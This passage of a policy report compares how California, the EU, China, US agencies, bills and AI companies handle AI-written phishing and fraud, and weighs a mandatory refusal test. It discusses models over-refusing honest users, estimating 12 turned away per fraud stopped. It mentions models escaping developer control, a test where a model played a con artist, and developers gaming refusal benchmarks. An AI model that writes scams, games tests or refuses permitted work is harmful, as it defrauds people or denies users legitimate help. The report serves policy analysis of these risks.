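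A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or acting "with no meaningful human oversight" in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting property by lying.

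A fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails falls outside the definition because the fraudster directs the work. An agent that ran a scam by itself could meet the definition, but at $3,000 per victim it would have to defraud more than 333,000 people. The Act doesn't define "single incident", so it is unclear whether that many separate payments would count as one. The Act also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, which probably rules out ordinary scam templates.

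Developers must also publish any general restrictions on how people may use the model. A company that bans fraud must therefore disclose the ban, but not how often the model helps with fraud anyway. The Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That would not cover an inflated phishing score, but general consumer-protection law might.

California's SB 53 sets no pass mark and, according to an analysis prepared for the state Legislature, "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), the state's attorney general enforces the Act, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. From 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the Act covers, but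 its task does not include widening the list of harms.

The computing threshold also leaves out many models that fraudsters can download. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The largest model in the GuardPhish test, with 27 billion parameters, would have to be trained on more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, far more than developers use for models of that size.

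### Europe's four listed risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show that they comply. The signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers who don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, began a year later.

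*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Phishing is closest to harmful manipulation, though it can also be the first step in a cyberattack. The code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or tailored messages to distort the beliefs or behaviour of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It gives particular weight to long exchanges in which people don't realise what is happening, which nearly describes a romance scam.

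However, signatories have to interpret the list using the Act's definition of systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market. Writing a scam email doesn't meet the first condition, since small, old models can do it. An agent that finds, befriends and defrauds thousands of people without help might meet both.

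Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four the code names. The code's examples include risks to economic security and privacy, and risks from illegal or false content. A developer could add fraud on that basis, but it would initially decide for itself whether fraud counts as a systemic risk.

If fraud did qualify, the code would require much more than the phishing-related tests in current system cards. Evaluators would have to get as much out of the model as a real fraudster could. If the case for release depended on safeguards, they would also have to test those safeguards against jailbreaks and retraining. They would have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, about as long as the phishing trial in Braunschweig took. The developer would then send the AI Office a report with at least five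 random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials could use these to check whether an answer scored as harmless was a usable scam letter.

Under the code, each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin and explains its reasoning. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it must keep adding safeguards and reassessing. Independent evaluators take part unless the model is similar to one that has already passed or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

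### China's numerical refusal test

Among these instruments, only China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 includes a numerical refusal test. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it supports the registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion, so developers of such services have good reason to follow it.

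The main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of the 31 listed safety risks. The refusal test is in an appendix of reference methods. Developers write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers draw 300 or more from each set. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and at most 5% of those drawn from the second.

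The 31 risks include neither fraud nor phishing. The nearest heading is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which would include a scam email because fraud is illegal in China. A phishing message might also count as false and harmful information or as a violation of someone's rights.

A model could pass the refusal test without refusing any phishing requests. The set of 500 questions needs only 20 on each of 17 risks, so it might contain just 20 on "other" prohibited content, and a random draw of 300 would include about 12 of those. If the model answered all 12 and refused everything else, its refusal rate would still be 96%. Those 12 questions would also have to cover every kind of crime that has no category of its own, so perhaps one or two would be about fraud.

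The questions that a model should answer aren't much help in testing for phishing misuse either. They must cover subjects such as China's political system, culture and history, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. They needn't include requests for a genuine bank alert or a staff training exercise, so a model could refuse every request from phishing trainers and still stay under the 5% refusal limit.

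Chance affects the result too. A model that refuses only 93% of all such questions would reach 95% on a sample of 300 about one time in ten. A developer could improve its odds by testing repeatedly and keeping the best result.

Developers, regulators and outside evaluators can all use these testing methods. In an introduction to its English translation of the standard, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, but its chatbot wrote fake tax demands and bank alerts for Reuters in 2025, shortly before the standard took effect. The standard applies only to services offered to the public, so it does not cover a fraudster who downloads a model and runs it privately.

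### Government tests for national security

In May 2026, CAISI made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier partnerships with AI developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings. CAISI shares information with the companies to encourage voluntary improvements. The announcement does not mention a pass mark or fraud.

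Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions shows what a model can do, but not whether the public version would refuse to write a phishing email.

The agreements may be less voluntary than they sound. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed system of compulsory approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

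### Bills before Congress

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's requirements could remain in force.

The FRONTIER Act dates from July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among its original requirements. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and it is now the least prescriptive of the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

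The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability provision might cover an agent that phishes strangers to finish a legitimate task, but it seems less likely to cover a chatbot that writes a scam letter at its user's request.

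Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill as part of a wider framework, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June draft of that framework dropped the requirement, found in California and New York law, that catastrophic harm come from a "single incident". Without that requirement, a regulator might be able to count the combined losses from many small frauds as catastrophic harm.

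Congress has also considered AI fraud more directly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft included provisions on fraud deterrence from other bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a separate proposal, the AI Scam Prevention Act, which would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. That ban would apply to the person who commits the fraud and would not require anyone to test a model.

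### What the companies require of themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI forbid fraud in their usage policies. These policies let them close a scammer's account and are the basis for most misuse tests, but they don't commit the companies to withholding a model that does badly on those tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 even though its harmless response rate through the interface was the lowest of the four models compared.

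The companies' safety frameworks set conditions for release, mainly for much larger dangers such as mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic also has thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the test it reported for these simulated an influence campaign rather than fraud.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing severe risks, used to include persuasion. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models on persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. It would not release a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards. In MakeMePay, a later persuasion test that was close to fraud, a model playing a con artist tried to get money from another model.

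In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the revised version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions across society. The company said it would address them through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and misuse investigations.

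This is a reasonable decision for a framework about sudden disasters, but the criteria exclude almost any harm that builds up through many small losses, even if the total is large. OpenAI's explanation dealt mostly with politics, which leaves fraud to the usage policy and account monitoring.

The persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from its framework measured how persuasive models were, not whether they refused phishing requests. It was the part of the framework most likely to delay a release because a model was too good at deceiving people. Three months after the change, the EU code listed harmful manipulation among its four risks. As a signatory, OpenAI now has to assess a risk that overlaps with the one it dropped, at least where the targets are large populations or important decision-makers.

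### The case for a mandatory phishing test

Phishing guardrails differ widely between models, and buyers can't easily find out how well a given model's guardrails work. In the GuardPhish test, one model refused nearly every request for a phishing email and another wrote nearly all of them. The system cards for Opus 5 and Astra give no phishing score that a bank or school could use to compare the two models.

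Customers may not demand stricter guardrails, because the people who lose money to phishing are usually not the ones using the model. A retired person can't avoid a scam by choosing a safer chatbot, because the scammer can use a different one. If only one company tightens its rules, it may also lose users to less restrictive rivals, as Steven Adler told Reuters. A test that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

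In a study by Heiding and Lermen, 11% of older volunteers clicked on AI-written scam emails. The researchers call for common evaluation protocols, mandatory monitoring and liability. Under a common protocol, every developer would use the same requests, number of attempts and grading rules, so scores would be comparable across models. Monitoring could catch fraud that becomes visible only across many requests.

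Liability would give developers a reason to prevent fraud that the test didn't anticipate. But it would be hard to apply, because victims can rarely show which model wrote a message, or whether any model did. The developer's records might provide the answer, so liability would probably work better if developers also had to monitor use. Keeping and searching those records would also put honest users under more surveillance.

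A sceptic could accept that guardrails are uneven and still doubt that a legally required test would protect anyone. Independent researchers found these differences without a law requiring tests. The trial with older volunteers can't show how many of the clicks would have happened without AI. None of the studies described above measured whether people lose less money when models refuse more requests. A mandatory test might improve models' scores while fraudsters switched to other tools.

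### The case against

One objection to a legal requirement is that models add too little to fraud to justify it. The UK AI Security Institute's study supports this objection, but it did not measure how much labour models save, and they saved a lot in the email trials. A mandatory test could account for this by measuring how many usable messages someone can get from the model in an hour, as well as whether it refuses the first request.

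Fraudsters can also switch to open-weight models that no longer refuse anything. This is the most serious practical problem with the proposal, because a national law can't recall copies people have already downloaded. But the substitutes may be worse, as the uncensored models were in Ji and colleagues' test of phishing pages, or less convenient than the free version of ChatGPT that workers used in Duncan Okindo's compound. Making the best and easiest tools less useful to fraudsters could make fraud harder without stopping it.

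A pass mark would also encourage developers to train for the test. If the law required a 95% refusal rate, a company could train its model to refuse only the kinds of requests in the test. Keeping the requests secret, as MLCommons does with its official benchmark, and replacing them often would make this harder. The Chinese standard calls for monthly updates, but a developer that writes its own questions can still choose easy ones. The score would be trustworthy only if an independent body wrote the requests and ran the test.

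Stricter refusals would also affect honest users. For example, a model might receive a million requests a month for messages that could be used in phishing, 2% of them from fraudsters. A stricter model might raise its harmless response rate on the fraudulent requests from 90% to 98%, which would stop 1,600 more of them. If its over-refusal rate also rose from 1% to 3%, it would turn away 19,600 more honest users, about 12 for each additional fraudulent request it stopped.

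The Chinese standard offers a partial remedy by limiting how often a model may refuse legitimate questions. For phishing, those questions would need to include requests for real bank alerts, notices of changed bank details and phishing exercises for staff. Some honest and fraudulent requests would still be identical, so lawmakers would have to decide how many honest users a model may refuse.

These objections are weaker against a duty to publish results. California already requires large developers to publish risk summaries at release, and it could add the harmless response rate and over-refusal rate for phishing without setting a required level for either. Because both numbers would be public, developers would have less reason to refuse honest users. But the figures would be comparable only if companies used a common protocol, since the same model's score can change even when a single company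 updates its own test.
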